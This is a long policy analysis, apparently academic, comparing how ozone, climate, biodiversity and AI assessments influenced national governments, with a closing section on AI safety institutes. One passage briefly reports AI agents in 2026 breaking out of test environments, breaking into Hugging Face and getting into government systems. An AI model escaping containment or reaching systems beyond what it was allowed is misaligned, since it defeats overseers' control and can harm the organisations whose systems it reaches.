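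The second reason came after publication, so the report could have influenced it. But the letter relies on local evidence from a public inquiry that sat for 83 days in 2017 and 2018. The inspector who ran it found "a compelling case" for the road and thought new habitat would more than make up for the damage. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019), a briefing for members of the Welsh parliament, identifies this as the point on which Drakeford and the inspector differed most. Both had the same facts about the marshes, but Drakeford gave the harm more weight.

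Opponents can challenge a decision letter in court, so a minister has reason to leave out anything unnecessary. Drakeford may have had the Global Assessment in mind. But he wrote that either reason was enough alone, so the road would have failed on cost even without any report on nature. The Global Assessment therefore had no influence here under the narrow definition.

Domestic institutions have a better claim to credit for the decision. The Future Generations Commissioner, a standing public office in Wales, published a report on transport in September 2018, while the decision was pending, and later called the refusal "brave". Senedd Research mentions that report alongside a proposal to spend the road's budget on other forms of transport. The entry is right about the cost, the Gwent Levels and the climate emergency that Wales had declared in April, but wrong to credit the Global Assessment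 with the decision.

### Two reviews of IPBES

Two external panels have examined IPBES, and both found its science stronger than its effect on policy. The first reported in March 2019, before the Global Assessment. In its summary, which appears in IPBES's *Review of the effectiveness of the administrative and scientific functions* (2019), the panel called policy support the least successful of the organisation's four functions, which also include assessing knowledge, identifying what policymakers need to know and building capacity. IPBES's reports seemed to have reached global policymakers and, to a lesser extent, national ones, but had hardly reached the people who run conservation projects. The panel considered it too early to judge the reports' effect on policy. It advised IPBES to offer governments a range of options with the risks of each, and to involve national officials and practitioners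 when planning a report.

The second panel, Stott and colleagues, worked from March to October 2025. In its survey, 89% of respondents agreed that IPBES is scientifically independent and credible, and 88% agreed that its work is relevant to policy. Most respondents had some part in IPBES, so these figures are probably too high. The panel still concluded that governments used the reports too little, that the summaries could be long and academic, and that somebody had to adapt them to national conditions.

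IPBES is badly placed to help ministries use its findings. A technical support unit runs each assessment, but IPBES closes the unit six months after governments approve the summary, at about the time when a ministry might start asking what the findings mean for it. Assessment authors report few chances to help with outreach. Four of IPBES's other tasks have a task force, but policy support does not, and the small unit responsible for it can usually hold only one online dialogue with focal points per assessment. Six years after the first panel called policy support IPBES's weakest area, Stott and colleagues suggested that IPBES consider bringing back a task force for it.

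Focal points already work on drafts and nominations, so they can't easily make up for this. They often hear from the secretariat only through formal notifications, and some get translations late or not at all. In a separate survey of people involved with IPBES, respondents cited lack of money and competing work as the main obstacles to doing more.

The panel's recommendation to strengthen focal points is sensible, but IPBES has little money for it. It spends $7–8 million a year and takes in $4–7 million, with about twenty countries contributing regularly. At that rate its reserves will run out around 2028. The United States ordered its withdrawal from IPBES in January 2026. The ozone units, by contrast, have a fund that renews their grants every few years.

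### Platforms and national assessments

Governments and donors have tried two main remedies. A national platform brings a country's experts and officials together to contribute to IPBES reports and use the results. A national ecosystem assessment applies the IPBES model to a single country, in response to the complaint that global findings are too general. Germany's International Climate Initiative, a government fund, has paid for such work in countries including Cameroon, Colombia, Ethiopia and Vietnam through two UN-backed networks. It has also paid for training across fifteen West African countries.

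Stott and colleagues give examples of national responses to IPBES work. South Korea's National Institute of Ecology turns IPBES findings into projects for ministries. Japan cites the assessments in the papers for cabinet approval of its national biodiversity strategy. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has set up a national platform. IPBES work also informed Malawi's national ecosystem assessment and shaped discussion at biodiversity forums in Zimbabwe.

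South Korea went furthest towards carrying out a decision, and it is the one with a permanent, staffed institute whose work includes translating the findings. In Congo and Malawi, the result was a new body and another report, which may lead to policy later. This difference fits the claim that a matching agency makes uptake more likely, but South Korea and Japan are also much richer than Congo and Malawi, and the panel listed these cases as illustrations without checking them.

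Nigeria is a more interesting case because donors and UN agencies have supplied some of the capacity it lacked. According to TRACK, IPBES capacity-building led to a two-year Nigerian strategy for restoring degraded land in ways that help pollinators. The strategy is an actual policy document in a country without a dedicated pollinator body. But two years is a short time to change how people farm, and the TRACK entry does not record whether the strategy had a budget or what replaced it.

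Stott and colleagues found that joint training work by IPBES and its UN partners often remains temporary. Smirnov found that the ozone units in Central Asia lost files and staff within a few years, even though a treaty supported them. A platform that depends on a single grant is likely to be even more fragile. Researchers could check whether the platforms still have staff after the grant ends. They could also test whether ministries in those countries adopt and fund more of the recommendations than ministries in similar countries without a platform, a comparison neither review made.

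## The international AI reports and what governments did with them

Governments now receive two series of international assessments of artificial intelligence. Unlike the ozone panels, neither has a treaty behind it or a fund that pays for national offices.

The older series, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, to chair it (British government notice, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and two short updates that autumn. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated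 a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Governments met in Geneva five days later for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next annual report is meant for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

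### What the reports cover

Both reports deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The second *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and sorts these risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

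The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers more subjects, including farming, education, children's safety, and the poor performance of AI in most of the world's languages. It leaves out military uses because the General Assembly's resolution excludes them. Governments discuss military uses separately, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a growing number of UN meetings about them.

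The two series are linked. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the UN panel cites the second *International AI Safety Report*. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. This is a fair description of the problem, but a minister can use it to defend either a new law or a delay.

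Neither report recommends particular policies. The IPCC does not either, but governments had agreed on a temperature goal with which they could compare its findings, and no such goal exists for AI.

### The dispute over government approval

Both AI reports come out much faster than those of the IPCC, and governments have less control over them.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
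|---|---|---|---|
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |
| Governments' say over the text | Delegates approve the summary line by line | Government nominees comment on a draft, and the writers decide | None, as members have full discretion |
| Who sets the procedures | All member governments, in plenary | A published set of principles and procedures | The founding resolution leaves this open |
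| Event the report precedes | None fixed | An AI summit | The Global Dialogue |

The case for publishing AI assessments quickly is strong. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three to eight times in a year and more than a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle, so a report on that schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

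Governments disagreed about how independent the UN panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fervently opposed any channel for governments to influence it. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its forty members work mainly for large American ones.

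Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages a report's credibility, while too little makes it irrelevant to its intended users. He also thinks the AI panel's founding resolution is vague because governments could not agree on more. Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, the AI panel has no plenary of member states to settle rules on conflicts of interest and on how experts prepare reports.

The American withdrawal from the *International AI Safety Report* supports the case for keeping such assessments independent of governments. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second, but the report still came out on time. Under the IPCC's rules, a hostile delegation could have contested the summary sentence by sentence.

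Government approval of a report has helped people who later wanted to act on it. In 2009 EPA could present the IPCC's findings as the American government's own view, and the Dutch courts relied heavily on their government's acceptance of the IPCC's range. Nobody could make the same argument from either AI report. The UN panel's report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN, and the advisory panel for the other report gave "technical feedback only". A government that nominated an adviser has not accepted the findings, so a court or a campaign group would have less basis for holding it to them.

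But governments use the ozone panels' findings without approving them line by line, because they asked the questions and have a decision scheduled. The AI reports are independent, as the ozone panels are, but no scheduled decision depends on them. Ministers can mention a report at a summit or a dialogue, but neither obliges them to change anything.

### The American position

The United States matters more than any other country here because it has, by the UN panel's estimate, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. China has 15%, and companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading models.

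American policy changed direction before governments had time to respond to the first edition. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, the month the report came out. A few weeks later, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit. At the summit, Vice-President Vance said his administration was troubled by foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to Computer Weekly.

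The administration has also kept its distance from the UN's work. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* reports that the United States was absent from the launch of the Global Dialogue in 2025 and made an opposing statement at the Security Council, although Microsoft and Meta joined the discussion. China, by contrast, nominated an adviser for the second *International AI Safety Report*.

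American scientists still took part. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the second edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed it. Two Americans sit on the UN panel in a personal capacity. The federal government also has an institute that tests AI systems, but as with EPA and the IPCC, having an office that could interpret the report did not determine whether the government would use it.

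### Britain

Britain has the strongest connection to the report of any country. The British government commissioned the report and holds the copyright, and nine staff of its AI Security Institute (AISI) worked in the report's secretariat alongside a team from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, called the report an essential tool for policymakers in a foreword to the second edition. If a matching agency were enough to turn an assessment into policy, the effect should be visible in Britain.

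In Parliament, though, other sources were more prominent. The question for a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might escape human control, according to the House of Lords Library. Three weeks later, peers debated whether the government should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. Opening the debate, Lord Hunt quoted the head of Anthropic and a December 2025 report by AISI. None of the first five speakers mentioned the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The second edition came out five days after the debate, so only the first edition and its updates were available to them.

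On the day of publication, a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate on AI "where necessary" but carefully, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers pointed to AISI when answering later questions in March (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and July (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The July answer also mentioned a planned bill on "regulation for growth".

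By November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for the most advanced AI, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee praised AISI's expertise but stressed that it is not a regulator. The institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it is not guaranteed access to new models before release or a report when something goes wrong. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

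Britain is therefore further evidence that an agency is not enough to change policy, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The report makes no recommendations, so Britain cannot have rejected any. The committee also points out that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, so British ministers may have seen less to gain from legislating than American ones would.

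AISI may also make the international report less visible in Britain, because peers who want evidence about dangerous AI can quote a British public body that tests the models. The United States was in a similar position on ozone in the 1970s, when its own National Academy of Sciences wrote the review that informed the aerosol ban. If so, a count of citations would show little use of the international report in the countries best equipped to understand it. Some of the report's content could still reach ministers through AISI, whose staff also help to produce the report, but nobody outside government can easily measure that.

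### Australia and other governments

Australia's government has sent an adviser and also published a summary of the second edition. The summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, is on the website of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and links to the report. It names Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, as the country's representative on the advisory panel. The department concludes from the uncertainty about how fast AI will advance that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt "appropriate risk management practices".

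The department's page cites the report, which is the first step of uptake, and draws a mild lesson from it, but announces no rule or budget. In November 2025, ten months after the report's first full edition, Australia said it would set up an AI safety institute. The report could have contributed to that decision, but the page does not connect the two.

Japan, South Korea and Canada also have AI safety institutes, and each nominated an adviser, but their legislation had little in common. South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024, a month before the report's first full edition, so that edition can't have caused it, although the interim version was already out. Canada's main AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament. Japan passed a law in May 2025, mostly to promote AI. The report came out early enough to have influenced Japan's law, but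 that isn't evidence that it did. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act in 2024.

The other nominating countries include Chile, Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Ukraine. A fair comparison would search the laws, strategies, consultations and debates of all 29 countries for references to the report, then check whether countries with an institute referred to it more often. Nobody appears to have published such a search, so a lack of known references from a country does not show that its government ignored the report. A small ministry may also draw on a report without citing it.

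The UN panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, and that some are better able than others to act on existing evidence. In its view, this is why countries might differ in how they use the reports. This is nearly the same as the argument for a matching agency. But the panel also says that standard measures of capacity count investments, training programmes and institutions without recording what they achieve. Counting the countries that have institutes would have the same weakness.

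### California

The best-documented use of the *International AI Safety Report* comes from California, which had no AI agency of its own. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked three academic leaders, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on a better approach. Their group was temporary, so it counts as a substitute channel.

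The group published a draft in March 2025, which Bengio reviewed, and a final version in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that they "build directly upon" the international report to describe AI's capabilities and risks. They quote its account of the evidence dilemma at length and adopt its three categories of risk. From this, they argue that if governments lack evidence, policy should produce some by requiring companies to disclose more, allowing outside researchers access to models and setting up a system for reporting harmful incidents.

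Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Governor's Office (2025) called the law "responsive to the recommendations" of the group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says the bill "seeks to implement" them.

The law's opening findings mention the California group and its report but not the international one. However, one finding warns of risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the international report's three categories, and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Bommasani and colleagues had used nearly the same list to summarise the risks that the international report described as uncertain but growing. The phrase therefore probably passed from the international report to the California group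 and then into the statute.

The main provisions, in the text published by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, follow the group's emphasis on evidence:

- Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and must follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
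- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection.

Lawmakers had weakened the bill before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, although the California group had called third-party evaluation a key instrument. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The remaining requirements were fairly easy for the companies to meet. According to the law, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic supported the bill.

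This trace covers three of the four steps of uptake. A public report cited the assessment, legislators discussed that report, and a law followed. It is harder to show that the law would have been different without the international report. California's legislature had passed the stricter SB 1047 before the first full edition existed, so its concern did not come from the report. The California group also used the companies' own safety tests and histories of tobacco, energy and the internet, and it could have drawn on Stanford and Berkeley to review the science itself. The international report probably saved the group time and gave it a neutral description of the risks to put before a governor who had just rejected a bill on the subject. Under the narrow definition of influence, that is a small effect at most.

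Several of the same people worked on the international reports and on AI policy in California. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the California report, also helped write the second international edition. Singer later led a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, which Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the second international edition, helped write. Haas described the same pattern among ozone scientists and officials. Such a network can carry findings into policy without an agency, but few places have so many of the relevant experts within reach of the governor's office.

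California is also not a country, so its law does not disprove the claim that a national government needs an agency, but it does show that a temporary body can take an assessment as far as legislation. The law then had to give the continuing work to permanent offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the final law the department can only advise.

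### Policy changes with other causes

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that SB 53 "inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois". If so, the international report may have indirectly influenced those states too. But Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, that both states were already considering bills to make developers publish safety plans and undergo audits. California may have influenced the final wording of those laws, but it did not start the process.

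In 2026, AI incidents drew political attention more obviously than any report did. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Singer and colleagues count unauthorised access to outside databases among the once-hypothetical risks that models have now made real. The OECD's AI policy site, in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, says that agents escaping their test environments have intensified the debate about AI risks. The British committee's summary also cites agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

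Both assessments had covered this danger beforehand. Bengio and colleagues included loss of control among the main risks in February, and the UN panel wrote on 1 July that nobody could guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions. The ozone case followed a similar order, with scientists predicting damage for a decade and governments moving much faster once somebody had measured it. The reports may have helped officials interpret the incidents. Testing that would require internal government documents, such as briefings that ministers read in July and August 2026, and few of those are public.

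Academic authors have begun to use the two reports together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, cites both in a single note. Official use will be slower to appear. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and EPA did not base a finding on its work until 2009, so less than two years of AI reports can't show much either way. The first review by California's Department of Technology should provide better evidence, because it will show what a public office with a legal duty to assess the evidence reads.

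## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The AI cases are too recent to settle much by themselves, so the table compares them with the older ones. "Highest step" is the furthest point (cited, debated, adopted or carried out) at which the evidence connects an assessment with what a government did. Many of these governments did more, but for other reasons. "No fixed limit" means that the country had joined a treaty on the subject that set no binding number for it.

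| Assessment | Country | Matching body and kind | Legal trigger or duty to respond | Treaty | Money | Highest step | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 | United States | EPA (regulator) | Clean Air Act, court-backed deadline | Montreal Protocol | None | Carried out | Yes |
| Ozone, 1985 and 1988 | Britain | Environment ministry, review group (advisory) | None | Montreal Protocol | None | Carried out | Yes |
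| Ozone panels | Pakistan | Ozone unit (implementing) | None beyond the treaty | Montreal Protocol | Multilateral Fund | Carried out | So far |
| Ozone panels | Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Ozone units (implementing) | None beyond the treaty | Montreal Protocol | GEF, paid late | Carried out, with gaps | Offices fragile |
| IPCC, 2018 | Britain | Climate Change Committee (advisory) | Binding target, duty to respond | No fixed limit | None | Adopted | In law, but contested |
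| IPCC, to 2007 | United States | EPA (regulator) | A finding of danger forces rules | No fixed limit | None | Carried out | Repealed in 2026 |
| IPCC, 2007 | Netherlands | PBL (advisory) | Court order | Human rights convention | State subsidies | Carried out | Coal limits lifted in 2022 |
| IPCC reports | Switzerland | Federal environment office (ministry) | Court ruling | Human rights convention | None | Adopted, in small part | Under review |
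| IPCC, 2007 | India | Ministry, then a research network | None | No fixed limit | Little | Debated | New centre took over |
| IPBES, 2016 | Netherlands | Ministries | None | No fixed limit | National projects | Adopted | Unclear |
| IPBES, 2016 | Brazil | IBAMA (regulator) | None known | No fixed limit | None known | Adopted, in part | Unclear |
| IPBES work | Nigeria | No dedicated body | None | No fixed limit | Donor support | Adopted, for two years | Unclear |
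| AI reports | Britain | AI Security Institute (advisory) | None | None | State budget | Cited | Too early |
| AI reports | California | None, only a temporary group | None | None | None | Adopted | Too early |

Twelve of the fourteen cases have a standing public body responsible for the subject, so having one can't explain much of the difference in outcomes. Outcomes track binding obligations more closely. A treaty limit, court order or statute bound the government in eight cases, and the decision was carried out in six of them. The other two are Britain's net-zero target, which isn't due until 2050, and Switzerland, where the ruling dates only from 2024. In the six cases without a binding obligation, the evidence shows at most that a policy was adopted, not that it was carried out.

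That pattern is suggestive at best. The cases are not a random sample, the pollinator and AI policies are much younger than the ozone treaty, and a government that accepts a binding limit has usually already decided to act.

### The three claims

Among these cases, California is the strongest evidence against the claim that an agency is necessary, because a temporary group did the work of an agency there. But California is a state, and the report had only a small effect on its law. The closest national case is Nigeria's pollinator strategy, but the evidence for it is an unverified entry in IPBES's database.

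Nobody has refuted the claim for national governments, because almost every government has an environment ministry. If any such ministry counts as a matching agency, almost no country could provide a counterexample. Under a stricter definition that required staff assigned to act on the findings, India's 2008 action plan might be a counterexample, but somebody would still have to show that the IPCC caused the plan.

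EPA's record on greenhouse gases is the strongest case against the claim that an agency is sufficient, because EPA changed its position twice under the same section of the same law. The Supreme Court's 2007 ruling helps explain the first change but can't explain the second, because the ruling still stood in 2026.

A single case does less to undermine the claim that an agency makes change more likely. The strongest evidence against it comes from the four former Soviet countries in the table, whose use of the chemicals fell sharply even though their ozone units' grants came late. One would expect a permanent office to matter for work like controlling imports. Azerbaijan's poor record after the longest delay supports the claim.

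The evidence that agencies make policy last longer is weak. Britain's Climate Change Act has lasted through several governments, but New Zealand announced cuts to the role of its similar climate commission within six years of creating it, and the EPA undid its own rules without a vote in Congress. How hard a policy is to reverse seems to matter more than whether an agency supports it.

### What the wider studies found

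The Harvard-led project that Clark and colleagues introduce compared assessments more systematically than this. It had no hypotheses to test, because earlier theories did not predict when science would sway a policy. Its contributors therefore started from cases, including biosafety, persistent chemical pollutants, and sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii, and asked why some assessments had considerable influence and others very little.

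The project's main result is that an assessment's influence depends on its salience, credibility and legitimacy, which it has to earn separately from each audience. *The future of Global Environmental Assessments*, a review by Bennett, Reid and colleagues that counts more than 140 assessments since 1977, adds that these qualities can conflict. A report that takes up a politically urgent question may look less scientific.

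This result suggests how a domestic agency could help. Clark and colleagues describe one school of international relations which holds that governments distrust information from abroad because they suspect other governments of using it to gain an advantage. Indian officials had some reason for this suspicion when an American agency overestimated India's methane emissions. A minister may accept a finding more readily if a national body has checked it. But the person who conveys the finding need not work for an agency. Indian officials consulted think-tank directors they already knew.

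In 2007, the National Research Council reviewed eight assessments to advise the American government on its own climate reports. It chose assessments with similar objectives and enough documentation, and judged that all had limits but none was a failure. It then identified eleven elements of an effective assessment, including a clear mandate, enough money, a realistic treatment of uncertainty and independent review.

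The council's list does not include a national body to receive the report. The closest items are tools that help people use the results at different levels of government, and smaller regional assessments that take their context from a global one. This omission is only weak evidence that agencies don't matter, because the council was advising a government that already had several. The council also warned that global assessments matter less to decision-makers in developing countries.

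The most useful comparison is between the ozone assessments and the *Global Biodiversity Assessment* of 1995. About 1,100 experts wrote or reviewed the biodiversity report, which was meant to serve the UN biodiversity convention. But the convention's members had never authorised it, and they did not formally accept it or use it in their work. Its summary for policymakers ran to 56 pages, which probably made it harder to use. A report can therefore fail because no institution has committed to using it, although in this case that institution would have been a treaty body, not a national agency.

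Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), in *Global environmental assessments*, asked how influence happens. They studied the UN's fifth *Global Environment Outlook* and the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions from its fifth assessment, relying on the perceptions of people who had taken part. They describe two routes into national policy:

- Participants learn from the process, go home and translate the findings for the officials and experts who work out policy.
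- Publication revives public interest and gives people inside and outside government arguments for challenging the current policy.

Neither route requires an agency, though the first works better if the participant returns to a job where people listen to them. Participants have a motive to believe that their work mattered, so this is better evidence of how assessments might influence policy than of how much they do.

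Two workshops examined how global assessments are received in Finland. In August 2020, more than 40 people from universities, ministries, municipalities, campaign groups and companies discussed what the assessments are for. In September 2021, a second workshop brought in members of the country's three expert panels, on climate, nature and sustainable development. Participants valued the reports' authority, which can help a government defend a difficult decision. They also said the findings needed a lot of interpretation before anyone in Finland could use them, and that recommendations were often ignored when no one was named as responsible for them. They thought the panels had helped by explaining IPCC and IPBES findings to the press and public.

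Finland also shows that public bodies with relevant remits can turn the same idea into conflicting policies, even in a country with plenty of capacity. Its sustainable development panel treats the limits of nature as a ceiling on the economy. The national forest strategy treats economic, ecological, social and cultural goals as overlapping pillars and emphasises the economic ones. The forestry ministry used that reading to criticise the EU's forest strategy.

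The Dutch researchers Maas, Kok and Lucas (2020) reached similar conclusions in *Keeping global environmental assessments fit for purpose*, a study requested by two ministries. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people close to the assessments and held a workshop, and found that extra work is often needed for national governments to digest global findings. They work for PBL, which does that sort of work for the Dutch government, so they may be inclined to see the need for it.

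Maas, Montana and colleagues (2021) argue in *Effectively empowering* that global assessments are poorly connected to national systems of scientific advice. They also object to the question itself, because cities, companies, campaigners and indigenous communities act on environmental problems too, and a researcher who looks only at national governments and their focal points will miss much of an assessment's effect. The objection is fair, and the California and Urgenda cases support it. But including these actors makes influence harder to detect, and even the influence of a national body can be hard to trace. The paper cites a long study of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which found effects ranging from recommendations that ministers adopted quickly to a diffuse influence that nobody could separate from other causes.

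### Whether any study isolates the agency

None of the studies compares similar countries with and without a matching domestic agency. The Harvard project comes closest because its cases vary in place and audience, but it chose them to generate ideas, not to make this comparison. The National Research Council mostly asked about one country's needs. Riousset and colleagues studied participants, and the Finnish workshops took place in a country that already had the panels, so neither could show what happens without a domestic body to receive the assessment.

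To avoid the bias in the invented example of 100 countries, a researcher needs cases where an agency is present or absent for reasons unrelated to the country's concern about the problem. The late ozone grants are a good candidate, because in three of the four countries the delay began inside UNEP and was unrelated to the governments' concern about ozone.

The Multilateral Fund has paid for units in many more countries over three decades. If its records show whether each funding delay began in a UN office or in the country, researchers could compare imports and late reports during the funding gaps with those of countries whose money came on time. A clear rise during the gaps would be the best evidence yet that the units matter, though only for the last step of uptake.

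### Ranking the rival explanations

Agencies may explain only part of the difference, so other factors are listed below. Their order is a judgement, since nobody has measured these factors together.

Prior political will ranks first among the explanations. In Washington, policy changed when political will did, while EPA and its statute stayed the same. The Dutch cabinet likewise lowered its climate target although the country kept its experts. But political will is easy to infer from the result, so this explanation needs evidence from before the decision, such as West Germany's calls for strong ozone rules in the late 1970s. Political will is also not fully independent of the assessments. Margaret Thatcher's government gave up its resistance within months of the Ozone Trends Panel's report.

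The availability of cheap substitutes is a close second as an explanation. EPA, for example, banned CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators. Cost explains which parts of a problem a government tackles better than it explains when the government acts. The ozone case may also overstate the influence of science. According to the National Research Council, the ozone technology panel could leave costs out of its judgements because rapid innovation kept them low, and panels on other subjects can't count on that.

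Treaty deadlines, the third factor, help explain why governments carried out the ozone decisions, but the former communist countries outside the EU exceeded their limits for years under the same treaty. Governments also set deadlines after they have agreed to act, so deadlines can't explain why they agreed.

Funding matters a great deal in poor countries with factories to convert, but rich countries phased out the same chemicals without a fund.

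A concentrated industry comes last, since it can either help or hinder policy change. The ozone negotiators knew whom to talk to because there were few producers. According to the National Research Council, the technology panel succeeded while the firms' interests matched those of the policymakers, but struggled to attract industry experts once those interests diverged. But a few firms can capture a government's position, as Benedick suspected had happened in Europe. There are also few leading AI developers, and so far that has not led to any binding federal rules in the United States.

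A domestic agency probably matters less than political will and cost in the decision to adopt a policy. There is no good way to tell whether an agency matters more or less than deadlines and money in carrying the policy out, because the ozone units nearly always came with both.

### First adoption and carrying out

Before a government can adopt a policy, someone with expertise has to turn the global finding into a national proposal, but a temporary body can do this. California's group needed about nine months. The German inquiry commission on ozone and climate had legislators among its members, so parliament could absorb the findings quickly. In 1991 the commission proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 30% by 2005. It closed in 1994, eleven years before the target date.

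Carrying out a policy means licensing imports, checking car fleets or counting bees every year, which a commission that has closed can't do. Every case in the table that reached this step had a standing body. This is nearly true by definition, because nobody will record a policy as carried out if no public office does the work.

Assessments with international influence have also had trouble changing national policy. *A road map for global environmental assessments* (Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues, 2017) credits the IPCC with helping to build support for the Paris Agreement. But Bennett and colleagues regard the 1985 ozone assessment and the Montreal Protocol as arguably the high point of such influence, and say that later agreements have not led to enough national action. They add that environment ministries can lack the power to change policy, while finance and trade ministries shape much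 of the outcome. A domestic agency may therefore match an assessment's subject exactly and still be unable to do much about it.

The kind of agency also matters. Implementing units help carry out decisions but have had little to do with reaching them. The Climate Change Committee, an advisory body, did more before the decision. Ministers took its advice on the 2050 target within weeks but accepted less than a quarter of its policy recommendations. So regulators and implementing units seem to matter most for carrying out policy, but advisory bodies probably don't.

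### Assessments that lead to new agencies

An assessment can also lead to the creation of an agency. Ozone is again the clearest example, since without the science there would have been no treaty for the national ozone units to serve.

Sometimes an assessment builds a group of experts before any agency exists. In the early 1970s the US Department of Transportation ran a programme on how aircraft might affect the upper atmosphere. According to the National Research Council, it brought together specialists who had not previously formed a single field, and a few years later they were decisive in research on CFCs. India's network followed the IPCC's 2007 report, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo set up a national platform to work with IPBES. But assessments don't always have this effect. Switzerland refused to create an independent monitoring body, and nobody has shown that the *International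 AI Safety Report* led to Australia's institute.

The statistics are harder to get right when a report leads a government to set up an agency that then writes a rule. A researcher who compares countries with and without agencies will credit the agency with a change that the report began. A researcher who compares only countries with the same kind of agency will miss that part of the report's effect. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by recording whether the agency existed before the first report came out.

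A country's lack of a matching agency can be temporary, at least where reports come out regularly. But an agency created because of a report may depend on the few people who took the report seriously. After Jairam Ramesh left India's environment ministry, the next major national assessment came from a different ministry.

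## What this means for the design of national AI safety institutes

Britain opened the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and ten other countries now have something similar, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). These institutes are new and few have their own legislation, so governments can still change their design easily. The environmental cases offer some guidance on how to do so, but little on whether the British institute will get access to the models at all, which has recently been its supporters' main worry.

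### The institutes in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before and after release and advises ministers on the dangers. It has no statutory basis. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and that the government has not legislated for them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by October.

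The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At its launch, AISI was asked to test models, do research and share information, but not to read international assessments. In practice it is close to them, because its staff help produce the *International AI Safety Report* and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, has served on its advisory board.

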